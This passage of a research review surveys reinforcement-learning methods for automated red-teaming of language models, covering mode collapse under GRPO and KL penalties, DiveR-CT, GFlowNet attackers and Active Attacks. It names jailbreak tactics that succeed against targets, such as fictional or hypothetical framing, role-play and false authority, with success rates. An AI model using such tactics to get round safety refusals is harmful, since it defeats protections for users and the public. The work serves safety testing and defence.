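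Scaling also weakens the KL penalty, because the program normally divides only the rewards by the standard deviation. Dividing them by 0.016 has the same effect as making $\beta$ about 60 times smaller. For pass/fail rewards, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the scaled program maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for each goal instead of the success rate $p$. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, so the reward is strongest relative to the penalty when an attacker almost always fails or almost always succeeds. The function still depends only on the total success rate, so the best attacker under it also keeps successful attacks in their starting proportions.

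### Narrowing under graded rewards

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers with GRPO and graded scores. Their main attackers were open-weight models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the target was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that also served as the judge during training. For each reply, the judge gave marks from 0 to 10 for fit with the assigned goal ($a$), harmfulness ($c$) and detail ($d$), and the reward was

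$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

A harmful reply that fits the goal perfectly earns a reward of 1 with the top score for detail, but 0.6 with a detail score of only 2. A reply with full marks for fit and detail but none for harm earns 0.5. A second reward, with half the weight, measured how well the attack itself kept to the goal and followed the strategy in the attacker's instructions, and how coherently it read. The program scaled each reward separately within the group before adding them.

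On goals held back from training, the larger attacker's single-prompt attacks succeeded 23.3 percent of the time before training and 79.1 percent after. During training, the attacker's token entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, kept falling.

To test whether raising entropy would bring back variety, the researchers trained three copies of the attacker for 200 steps and had each write eight attacks per goal. The first copy had no entropy control. The second received a bonus for high entropy over its first five tokens, where an attack's strategy usually takes shape. The third used updates rebalanced so that they wouldn't lower entropy overall.

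| | No control | Entropy bonus | Rebalanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean cosine distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus added a little variety but lowered success by about ten points. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that nearly all of those from the first and third copies used a fictional framing. The second copy added professional settings, but the researchers considered this a superficial change, since every attack still placed the request inside a harmless-looking scenario. A stronger bonus made the attacker incoherent. They concluded that the collapse is in strategy and that the reward drives it, because comparison within a group favours whatever framing works reliably and does not encourage alternatives.

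That explanation fits how graded rewards are calculated, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations. All three copies of the attacker had been trained, so there was no untrained attacker to compare them with, and the evidence that variety declined is the falling entropy and the researchers' own reading. The second reward also rewarded the attacker for following a strategy it had been given, which may explain some of the sameness. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training with several sets of instructions, but they did not try this.

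Narrow attacks may also limit what a target learns from them. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter target in alternation with the larger attacker. The target's failure rate fell from 18.8 to 4.7 percent on a standard benchmark, but only from 39.3 to 24.0 percent on jailbreak prompts that people had circulated online. They think the attacker's narrow range may explain the smaller drop.

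### Narrowing under a pass/fail reward

Tava later tried to reproduce this narrowing with a pass/fail reward instead of graded scores. The attacker was again a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its instructions named a behaviour to elicit but described no tactics, so any narrowing could not come from following a prescribed strategy. The target was Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. After every two attacker updates, the target trained on pairs of answers that taught it to prefer a short refusal to the harmful reply it had given. It also trained on harmless requests so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

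Tava ran this three times from different random seeds, with 12 rounds and 24 attacker updates in each run. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours outside its training set. The main measure was retained diversity, which is the average cosine distance between attacks on the same behaviour divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. Tava decided before training that an attacker would count as narrower only if its retained diversity and the whole 95 percent interval were below 0.75 while its attacks remained effective.

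All three runs met the criterion at round 12, and none had met it at rounds 4 or 8.

| After the last update | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained diversity | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Retained diversity, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success, before and after | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
| Growth in average attack length | 1.89 times | 1.16 times | 2.07 times |
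| Hypothetical framing among successes | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The success rates are against the original target, without its later training.

Diversity rose at first in runs 1 and 2. In run 1 it reached 1.41 times its initial level after one update and stayed above the initial level for eight updates. In run 2 it reached 1.66 times its initial level after the second update. Run 3 began near 1 and then declined. The estimates first dropped below 0.75 between updates 10 and 12, but they continued to fluctuate, and run 1 recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 over two updates. Measuring diversity only at the beginning of runs 1 and 2 would have suggested that training increased it.

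Part of the later decline in diversity may come from attack length. Longer attacks are closer together in the embedding space even before training, and the attacks grew longer in every run. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retained diversity was 0.68 to 0.72. Every interval then stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75, so no run would have met the criterion. The length matching was rough, because nearly all the later attacks in runs 1 and 3 fell into a single open-ended length band.

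Tava used an automatic labeller to sort successful attacks into seven tactic families. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for none of the untrained attackers' successes, 14.4 percent of successes over the first three updates, and 63.2 percent over the last three. Requests to reformat the content fell from 65.0 to 15.7 percent. The starting figures come from only 20 successes, so the 14.4 percent, which comes from 541, is a safer baseline. The shift toward hypothetical framing was about as large among short attacks as among long ones.

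The last row of the table shows that runs 1 and 3 used different mixes of tactics, although they retained the same diversity. One family supplied 79 percent of run 1's final successes, while most of run 3's came from four families. Embedding distance and the mix of tactics are evidently different measures, even though the labeller used the same sentence encoder.

The idealised optimum can account for some of these results. Almost all of the untrained attackers' attacks failed, and Tava measured distance across all valid attacks, so some of the lost spread may have been among failed attacks. The change of tactics is harder to explain this way, because a pass/fail reward should leave the mix of successful attacks unchanged. Randomness in the target's replies can't explain much of it either, since the target always gave its most probable answer. But the target kept changing, and as it learned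 to refuse the early tactics, others may have become the only ones that worked. The family shares also pool 96 training behaviours, and the harder ones, which contribute successes only later, may require different tactics.

Tava's experiment can't show which of these explanations is right. Every run used the same pass/fail reward, the same retraining of the target and the same four techniques for stabilising the updates. Without runs that used a graded reward, a fixed target or no stabilisers, we can't attribute the narrowing to the pass/fail reward. Tava also decided to stop at round 12 after seeing that the latest intervals were below 0.75, which makes those intervals look more certain than they are. The runs do show that an attacker can become much more successful and less varied with no graded score in its reward. Wallace and colleagues hoped that an improving target would force the attacker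 in OpenAI's system to vary its attacks. Tava's runs count against that hope, because the attacks narrowed even though the target was retrained.

Both studies assigned the attacker its goals and compared attacks only within a goal, so their evidence concerns wording and tactics. They could not have shown an attacker abandoning one failure class for another, as Perez and colleagues' attacker was free to do.

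### Why training strays from the optimum

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used a task simple enough to compare with the theory. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output a random number, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. The starting model was more likely to answer 1, and at the optimum the two answers would have kept the same relative probabilities. But across four strengths of KL penalty and several seeds, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving a single answer. Most of these runs settled on 1. The optimum can't explain why the others settled on 2, which was the less likely answer under the starting model.

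Chance can narrow the attacks. Suppose an attacker uses role-play and false authority equally often and both work equally well. If a group contains four successes, the probability that they divide unevenly between the two tactics is 62.5 percent. When three of the four use role-play, the update favours role-play, so the next group will probably contain more of it, and a pass/fail reward does not correct the imbalance.

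Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) analyse this drift in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. They first show that an ideal update under a pass/fail reward preserves the proportions among successes, as the formula for the optimum suggests. They then consider a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, all given the same reward. On average its parameters don't move, but under a condition on the curvature of the entropy, its expected entropy falls with each update. In a toy case with two tactics, if an update moves the share of role-play from 50 percent to either 40 or 60 with equal chance, the average is still 50, but the probability that two attacks use different tactics drops from 0.50 to 0.48. A single update may increase variety, but over many updates the losses outweigh the gains. Huang and colleagues think this accounts for part of the collapse in reinforcement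 learning, where real rewards add further pressures.

Early successes make the drift harder to reverse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as concentrating on one solution once the model has found it and no longer exploring others. This could happen in Tava's training, where each update uses 1,536 attacks. A tactic that the attacker uses once in 1,000 attacks will appear once or twice per update. If a more popular tactic pushes it down to once in 10,000, it will appear in only about one update in seven and earn no reward in the others. The attacker also uses one set of parameters for all the behaviours, so a tactic that succeeds early on a few easy behaviours can become more common on the rest before the attacker has tried much else there.

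The drift can continue after an attacker has stopped failing. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find routes through a network of 100 points, with a reward of 1 for any valid route. Without a KL penalty, the model reached perfect accuracy on its training problems, then kept losing variety until it gave only one route for each pair of points. They also prove that variety does not rise on average at that stage. Unlike their program, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the reward would stop changing the attacker once every attack in a group succeeded.

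A KL penalty should pull the attacker back toward its starting proportions, but perhaps only very weakly. An attacker that drops one of two equally common and equally successful tactics has a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69, from the optimum. At $\beta=0.43$, this lowers its penalised reward by 0.30, nearly a third of the reward for a success. At Tava's setting of $\beta=0.005$, the reduction is 0.0035, about the same as if the success rate fell by a third of a percentage point.

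### Whether the KL penalty protects variety

Some results appear to contradict the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that KL penalties prevent mode collapse, because the optimum multiplies each starting probability by a positive number, so anything the starting model could write keeps some chance of appearing. The proof is sound, but that chance can be too small to matter. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with $\beta=0.001$, a common setting, if the starting model is equally likely to write two texts, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward text more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other, so no tester will ever sample the other.

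Experiments by Wang and colleagues support the penalty. In their route-finding task, models with a KL penalty still produced many different valid routes at the end of training. A stronger penalty preserved more of them but lowered accuracy. The lower accuracy is expected from the formula. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks, the best attacker would succeed nearly always at $\beta=0.1$ but only 53 percent of the time at $\beta=0.43$. Wang and colleagues add that the penalty helps only if the starting model is reasonably capable.

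The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two groups define "collapse" differently. Wang and colleagues say a model collapses when it loses variety it once had. GX-Chen and colleagues also require every high-reward answer to have a high probability, including answers the starting model rarely gave. By that standard, an attacker that starts out provoking nine insults for every leak and keeps that ratio has failed. The stricter standard is often the relevant one for red teaming, because testers most need help finding the failures that a language model's attacks rarely target.

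When the rarer attack also has the higher reward, $\beta$ determines which one the trained policy favours. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a likely answer had a reward of 0.75 and an answer about one seventh as likely had a reward of 1. According to the formula, the two become equally probable at $\beta=0.132$, and the trained policy switched to favouring the rarer answer between 0.15 and 0.10. A weaker penalty can thus help an attacker reach rare failures, but only if they already have higher rewards than the common ones.

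*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) finds that training concentrates more strongly on single peaks as $\beta$ shrinks, and that nothing protects diversity when $\beta$ is zero.

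Researchers also disagree about whether a different penalty would work better. The usual one, the reverse KL divergence, penalises the model for writing what the starting model wouldn't, while the forward version penalises it for neglecting what the starting model would have written. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that the field has overlooked alternatives to the reverse version and that a better choice can counter the loss of diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues reply in effect that the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more. When all successes earn equal rewards, the optimum under either version keeps them in the same proportions as in the starting model, so a rare success stays just as rare relative to a common one.

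Their own remedy changes the reward. For any answer whose reward reaches a threshold, they substitute

$$\bar R(x)=R(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where $z$ is a successful answer that the starting model finds likely. The rarer the answer, the larger the supplement. Putting this into the formula for $\pi^*$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$, so every answer above the threshold ends up with the same probability. In the task with two numbers, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended chat requests, the average count of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96 with ordinary GRPO and 4.62 with the new reward and a forward penalty. With the usual reverse penalty it was 4.14, a difference within the margin of error. The average difference in meaning between answers didn't increase in either case.

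GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method on language tasks and drug molecule design, but not on red teaming. In red teaming, giving every successful text equal probability would have two drawbacks. Strange wordings that happen to work would become as likely as natural ones, which defeats much of the purpose of a KL penalty. The attacker could also still find some kinds of failure far more often than others. If 10,000 prompts can draw an insult and 100 can draw a phone number, an attacker that chooses evenly among them will report about a hundred insults for every phone number.

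## The claim that attackers should not maximise harm scores

Replies that score 0.96 and 0.83 both count as failures, and Zhao and colleagues argue that testers should treat them equally. A classifier's score often reflects confidence that a reply is harmful, not how much harm it would do, and people might judge the lower-scoring reply to be worse.

Researchers have tried two ways of changing the objective. Zhao and colleagues have the attacker maximise variety, provided that harm scores reach a threshold. Others train the attacker to sample attacks in proportion to their reward, so it still produces weaker attacks, but less often.

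### Turning the harm score into a constraint

Zhao and colleagues' method, DiveR-CT, sets the attacker this problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{variety}}(x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[s(y)\big]\ge\tau$$

Here $s(y)$ is a classifier's probability that the reply $y$ is toxic, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The variety reward is higher for attacks that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning, and includes the usual KL penalty and an entropy bonus. A second constraint requires the attacks to read as language.

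The training program turns the constraint into a reward term, $\lambda\,(s-\tau)$, whose weight $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each batch, it compares the batch's average score $\bar s$ with the threshold and updates the weight:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda\,e^{\alpha\lambda(\tau-\bar s)}$$

The step size $\alpha$ is 0.2. With $\tau=0.7$ and $\lambda=1$, a batch that averages 0.6 raises the weight to 1.02, and a batch that averages 0.8 lowers it to 0.98. These changes compound as long as the attacks stay on one side of the threshold. The program also divides the combined signal by 1 plus the multipliers. If we ignore the language constraint, the harm score therefore gets 80 percent of the weight at $\lambda=4$ and 20 percent at $\lambda=0.25$.

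Once the attacks clear the threshold, variety gradually outweighs harm in the reward. The attacker drifts toward unfamiliar attacks, the average harm score falls below the threshold, and the weight on harm rises again. Zhao and colleagues observed this oscillation in their runs and believe it helps, because after each swing the attacker can return to the threshold with a different topic.

The method doesn't quite do what the argument about 0.96 and 0.83 recommends. As long as $\lambda$ is positive, the reply scoring 0.96 still earns $0.13\lambda$ more than the one scoring 0.83. The threshold also applies to the average score rather than to each attack, so an attacker can satisfy $\tau=0.7$ with seven replies that score 1 and three that score 0. Something like this probably happened, since thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 gave success rates of 86.9, 68.6 and 48.5 percent, as one would expect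 if most replies scored close to 0 or 1. In that case, lowering the threshold mainly lets the attacker fail more often. To count all successes equally, a designer would need a cut-off for each attack, which amounts to a pass/fail reward with variety terms added.

### Variety at matched success rates

Zhao and colleagues compared DiveR-CT with plain reinforcement learning and with the curiosity method of Hong and colleagues, which maximises the harm score but adds a novelty bonus. Attacker and target were both copies of GPT-2, a small 2019 model that was already old at the time, tuned to follow instructions. The target's replies stopped after 20 tokens. Each run produced 512,000 attacks, and the figures are averages over three runs.

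| | Attack success rate | Vendi score, wording | Vendi score, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity method | 86.8% | 0.526 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.728 | 0.110 |

The Vendi formula can't give a value below 1, so these scores must be rescaled, and only the comparisons between methods are informative. The curiosity method, which has no threshold, already achieves most of the improvement over plain reinforcement learning. DiveR-CT's score for meaning is about 45 percent higher than the curiosity method's.

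DiveR-CT also changed the novelty bonus to compare each attack only with the most similar earlier ones, but the constraints seem to matter more. With the older bonus and a success rate of about 69 percent, DiveR-CT scored 0.117 for semantic diversity, compared with 0.084 for the curiosity method at the same success rate. The full version of DiveR-CT scored 0.123. The score was still 0.120 when the language constraint was turned back into an ordinary reward, so the harm threshold is probably the source of most of the gain.

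This is a little surprising, because a fixed weight should in principle do just as well. $\lambda$ has a particular value at the optimum of the constrained problem, and an attacker with its weight fixed at that value has the same optimum. Zhao and colleagues had already tuned the curiosity method's weight to match the success rate. So the advantage probably comes from changing the weight during training rather than from a better goal.

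A weight that adjusts automatically also saves the designer from guessing its value. When Zhao and colleagues switched to the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, which resist attacks better, the curiosity method's default weight no longer suited the target models and its success rate fell sharply. DiveR-CT raised its weight on harm until it reached the success rate the researchers had chosen, and its attacks were still more varied than the curiosity method's.

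### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce each possible output with probability proportional to its reward. If only three attacks exist and they earn rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05, the trained attacker should write them 58, 39 and 3 percent of the time. An attacker that maximises reward would write only the first.

The usual training loss for language models is called trajectory balance:

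$$L(x)=\big(\log Z+\log p(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2$$

Here $p(x)$ is the attacker's probability of writing the attack $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of the attack's tokens. $Z$ is a number the program learns along with the attacker. The loss is zero for every attack only if $p(x)=R(x)/Z$. Because probabilities add up to 1, $Z$ must then equal the sum of all the rewards, which is 1.55 in the example.

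Suppose the attacker writes the 0.9 attack 85 percent of the time. The expression in brackets is then +0.38, so the update makes this attack less likely, although it has the highest reward of the three. An ordinary policy-gradient update would have made it more likely. If the attacker writes the 0.6 attack 10 percent of the time, the expression is −1.35 and the update makes that attack more likely. The loss also works for any text whose reward is known, so the attacker can keep learning from successful attacks it found long ago.

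Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, brought this method to red teaming. Their reward was

$$R(x)=s(x)^{1/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $s(x)$ is the geometric mean of a classifier's scores for several replies and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the starting model's probability of writing the attack. They set $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$, so the attacker aims for probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,s(x)^{10}$.

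This is the same distribution that maximises reward under a KL penalty when the reward is the logarithm of the score, so proportional sampling changes the goal less than it seems to. With the tenth power, a reply that scores 0.96 gets 4.3 times the reward of one that scores 0.83. An insult that scores 0.9 gets about 3.6 trillion times the reward of a leaked phone number that scores 0.05. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, by Li and colleagues, makes a related criticism of FlowRL, which applies the GFlowNet approach to reasoning models. The paper argues that FlowRL still minimises the reverse KL divergence and so remains prone to concentrating on a few solutions.

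Lee and colleagues also found the method hard to tune. Depending on $\beta$, their attacker was either successful and repetitive or varied and mostly unsuccessful. They solved this with a second stage, which saves every first-stage attack that scores above 0.7 and is reasonably probable under the starting model. Training then restarts from the starting model, which learns to imitate the saved attacks, all weighted equally. In this stage a 0.96 attack and a 0.83 attack do count the same, as Zhao and colleagues wanted, because the cut-off applies to each attack separately.

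The attacker was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, the second stage raised its success rate from 11.6 percent to 85.2 percent. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the two-stage attacker succeeded 62.7 percent of the time, with a mean cosine distance of 0.68. After the second stage, the choice of $\beta$ no longer mattered much.

A plain reinforcement-learning attacker did even better against Gemma, at 98.5 percent, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time. When Lee and colleagues tried its attacks on ten other models, they worked on one and failed completely on the other nine. The two-stage attacker's prompts worked on all ten, with success rates from 23 to 77 percent. A developer who relied on the plain attacker might have concluded that those nine models were safe.

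Equal weighting still leaves some of the first stage's bias in place. If the first-stage attacker produced 900 insults and 10 leaks that passed the cut-off, the second-stage attacker learns to produce them in roughly that ratio.

### Where the first successes come from

Zhao and colleagues object that a GFlowNet attacker faces a chicken-and-egg problem, since it needs successful attacks before it can sample in proportion to their success. Lee and colleagues' attacker first trained on 3,003 harmful prompts from two public collections. DiveR-CT's attacker started without such prompts. It received three ordinary instructions and wrote a fourth, and only about one in a thousand of its attacks worked before training.

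The trajectory-balance loss supports this objection. An attack that would reveal a phone number might earn a high reward but have far too low a probability of being sampled, and training can't detect this until the attacker generates it. Policy-gradient attackers have the same limitation, but a novelty bonus at least rewards them for trying unfamiliar attacks, whereas proportional sampling does not.

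Later experiments suggest that the attacker needs only a few initial successes. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-stage method with newer models. Its attacker succeeded 8 percent of the time after preliminary training on harmful prompts and 79 percent after the full procedure. In *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026), an attacker with only the preliminary training succeeded about twice in 1,024 attempts, but one given GFlowNet training from a similar start succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

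The starting prompts still affect what the attacker finds. Ozcam and colleagues noticed that Lee and colleagues' collection was mostly hate speech and contained many near-duplicates. They removed these and added 600 prompts of their own, and the results improved in both English and Turkish. A few successes with one kind of failure may be enough for the attacker to learn it well, but these experiments don't show that the attacker then finds kinds absent from its starting prompts.

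### Retraining the target during the search

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles et al., 2025) found that GFlowNet attackers could still settle on one failure class. In its examples, a plain GFlowNet attacker kept asking, in slightly different words, for private information about people.

Their method changes the target instead of the reward formula. The attacker trains for a while, and the program saves the attacks that score above a cut-off. The program then trains the target to refuse those attacks, so they stop earning reward. It resets the attacker to its starting state, empties the attacker's store of past attacks and begins another round. At the end, a new attacker learns to imitate the attacks from all the rounds. The researchers expect the attacker to find easy failures first and harder ones in later rounds.

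To see whether this produced different kinds of failure, Yun and colleagues measured categorical distance, the share of attack pairs that a safety classifier assigns to different categories, such as privacy and violent crime. GFlowNet attackers and novelty-rewarded attackers both had fairly high cosine distances but much lower categorical distances. Active Attacks raised the categorical distance while keeping a high success rate. Variety grew with each round and levelled off after about five. The extra training of the target took 1 hour and 18 minutes, on top of 22 and a half hours for the attacker.

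This is compatible with the experiments of Tava and of Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose attackers became narrower even though their targets kept learning. Those attackers carried their habits from one round to the next, whereas Active Attacks discards the attacker after each round and keeps its findings. Each attacker can therefore be narrow as long as the next one focuses on different failures. Yun and colleagues' attacker also had no assigned goals, so it could move to a new failure class.

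Yun and colleagues also applied the procedure to a plain reinforcement-learning attacker and to one with a novelty bonus. Both produced attacks that were harder to defend against than the ones they produced without it. So an attacker can keep maximising the harm score and still find a wider range of attacks, as long as its earlier successful attacks are no longer rewarded.

### Cut-offs and crowding

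Kwon and colleagues traced part of the narrowness of GFlowNet attackers to $Z$, which is a sum over every text the attacker could write and therefore hard to estimate. Their loss compares two attacks at a time:

$$L(x_1,x_2)=\left(\log\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

Dividing one probability by the other cancels $Z$ without changing the target distribution. The program also skips pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because a small difference may be noise from the classifier or from randomness in the target's replies.

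Skipping these pairs generally doesn't make scores of 0.96 and 0.83 equivalent, because both attacks are still compared with failed attacks. If a failed attack scores 0.1, those comparisons push the two successes toward 9.6 and 8.3 times its probability, which restores the ratio between them. Kwon and colleagues prove that the optimum is unchanged whenever such chains of comparisons connect all the attacks.

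A change in the reward had a larger effect than the new loss. Kwon and colleagues grouped the successful attacks among 1,024 attempts by meaning and counted each group as one unique attack. When the toxicity score was the only reward, they found no unique attacks, because the attackers wrote gibberish that the classifier scored as toxic. The table shows the results of different ways of keeping the attacks readable.

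| Reward | Unique attacks, ordinary loss | Unique attacks, pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Score times the starting model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Score, with a cut-off on the whole text's probability | 65 | 78 |
| Score, with a cut-off on its least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Multiplying by the starting model's probability, as Lee and colleagues do, favours text that model was already likely to write. A cut-off only requires the text to be readable enough. Replacing the graded term with a cut-off raised the count from 14 to 67 with the ordinary loss, and then changing the loss while keeping the cut-off raised it to 108. Zhao and colleagues' argument seems to apply at least as well to fluency as to harm.

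*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026), by Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, reaches proportional sampling with ordinary GRPO. The method divides each output's reward by the number of similar outputs in its group, with closer ones counting more:

$$\tilde R_i=\frac{R_i}{\rho_i},\qquad \rho_i=\sum_j e^{-\|y_i-y_j\|^2/2h^2}$$

where $y_i$ represents the output as a point in space and $h$ sets how close two points must be to count as similar. In a group of 16 successful attacks, suppose 12 use nearly the same role-play and the other 4 nearly the same false claim of authority. Each role-play attack then earns 1/12 and each false-authority attack 1/4, so training favours the rarer tactic. The pressure disappears when the two are equally common. If one tactic earned twice the reward, it would disappear when that tactic was twice as common.

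In a navigation task with four equally rewarding regions, Shekhawat and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO sent every attempt to a single region, while their version sent 23.6 to 25.8 percent of attempts to each. A GFlowNet also reached all four, with shares from 18.7 to 31.8 percent. The researchers did not test red teaming, where the result would depend on whether the distance between two outputs reflects a difference in failure class or only in wording.

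### Whether varied attacks make better training data

Developers often use successful attacks to train the target to refuse, so variety should matter for defence as well as for testing. Zhao and colleagues paired the successful attacks from each method with refusals, mixed them with twice as many ordinary instructions and trained the GPT-2 target on each mixture. They then tested the trained models on three outside benchmarks of harmful prompts. Models trained on DiveR-CT's attacks resisted best, followed by those trained on attacks from the curiosity method and then from plain reinforcement learning.

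These datasets differed in more than variety. The curiosity and DiveR-CT attacks came from runs with success rates of about 69 percent, while the plain attacks came from a run at 88.5 percent, where repetition was more severe. DiveR-CT's attacks were also somewhat longer and shared more wording with a human-curated set of harmful questions (an average overlap of 0.070, against 0.040 for the curiosity method). Perhaps DiveR-CT's attacks prepared the target better because they looked more like the benchmark prompts.

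For each of their attackers, Lee and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-2b-it to refuse 1,024 of its attacks, then tested every copy against every attacker. Only the copy trained on the two-stage attacker's prompts resisted that attacker, which succeeded 3.8 percent of the time against it and at least 81 percent of the time against the others. This is weak evidence about variety by itself, because a model should do well against the attacker whose prompts it trained on, and the novelty-rewarded attacker in this comparison had never succeeded against Gemma. The two-stage attacker succeeded 85.2 percent of the time against the copy trained on the novelty-rewarded attacker's prompts, the same rate as against the original model.

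Yun and colleagues compared two attackers that both worked, a plain GFlowNet and Active Attacks. A target trained on the GFlowNet's attacks failed on 31.28 percent of the attacks from Active Attacks, while a target trained on attacks from Active Attacks failed on 0.07 percent of the GFlowNet's. They describe this as a more than 400-fold improvement, but the ratio is that large because its denominator is close to zero. The gap of 31 percentage points is easier to interpret.

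They also used attacks found against one small Qwen model to train nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters. The table averages the results over the nine models. The test attacks came from the competing methods, not an outside benchmark.

| Source of the training attacks | Average share of test attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| Language model shown five examples | 75.3% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 72.7% |
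| Reinforcement learning with novelty bonus | 74.4% |
| GFlowNet | 76.6% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 98.6% |

In the first row, a language model that had seen only five examples wrote mostly ineffective attacks, but these prepared other models about as well as the attacks of three trained attackers did. Attacks that succeed against one target evidently do little to help defend another if they are similar to each other.

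Kwon and colleagues report the closest match in success rate. Their attacker succeeded 92.6 percent of the time and a plain GFlowNet attacker 93.8 percent, but theirs produced 134 unique attacks and the plain one about 18. Their attacker still succeeded 22.53 percent of the time against a target trained on the plain attacker's prompts, while the plain attacker succeeded only 0.03 percent of the time against a target trained on theirs. Their attacker's wider range of attacks probably explains this asymmetry, since the original success rates were too close to explain it.

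A target could also reach a high resistance rate by refusing too much. Yun and colleagues checked their retrained Qwen model on six standard tests, including school mathematics, and found little change, so it hadn't begun to refuse everything. But those tests measure knowledge and reasoning, and would not show whether the model now refuses harmless questions because they mention a weapon or a home address.

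### How far the score's ranking survives

Proportional sampling gives every attack with a positive reward some chance of being chosen, but it still favours those with higher scores. In the earlier example, with 10,000 prompts for insults and 100 for phone numbers, choosing evenly among prompts gave about a hundred insults for every leak. If the insults score 0.9 and the leaks 0.05, sampling in proportion to the raw score gives about 1,800 insults for every leak. Raising the score to the tenth power, as Lee and colleagues do, would in practice remove the leaks.

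A threshold on each attack removes the ranking among attacks that pass, which helps if the leak scores 0.75. If the leak scores 0.05, it fails any sensible threshold, and a threshold low enough to admit it would also admit many harmless replies. DiveR-CT's average threshold gives the attacker some room to write such an attack if it is novel enough. But when Zhao and colleagues prepared their safety-training data, they kept only attacks that scored above 0.5, so they would have discarded the leak.

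When Zhao and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, the Vendi score for meaning rose from 0.110 to 0.128, but the success rate fell from 87 to 49 percent. Testers can't use the classifier to decide whether this trade-off is worthwhile, because that depends on how much they value finding another kind of failure compared with another example of a known one.

Retraining the target can reverse the ranking. Once the target refuses the insults, their score might fall to 0.02, and the leak would then score higher, at 0.05. But Active Attacks saves only attacks that clear its cut-off, so the program would neither report the leak nor train the target to refuse it. The testers would see an empty list even if the attacker spent the entire round extracting phone numbers.

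## The claim that novelty must be rewarded

Thresholds and proportional sampling change how an attacker's reward depends on the harm score, but neither rewards the first attack of its kind more than the thousandth. Hong and colleagues think this is the main reason attackers settle on a narrow range of attacks. They propose rewarding the attacker directly for attacks unlike its earlier ones.

If an attacker has found three attacks that always work, it can earn the full harm score by repeating them, while most unfamiliar attacks would fail and earn less. The KL penalty doesn't directly discourage this repetition, because it compares the attacker's probabilities with those of the starting model and doesn't account for which attacks have already been sent. A stronger penalty does make the attacks more varied, but Hong and colleagues point out that it does so by pulling the attacker back toward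 the starting model, which may be bad at red teaming.

Tava later measured how much success an attacker risks by moving away from attacks that have worked. In three runs with a pass/fail reward, it matched each attack with the most similar one on the same behaviour from the previous round. The new attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the earlier one had succeeded than if it had failed. Staying close to a past success therefore earned roughly 0.10 to 0.15 more reward per attack, and a novelty bonus has to outweigh that.

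### The curiosity objective

Hong and colleagues call their method curiosity-driven red teaming. It adds three terms to the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x)+\lambda_1B_{\text{wording}}(x)+\lambda_2B_{\text{meaning}}(x)\big]$$

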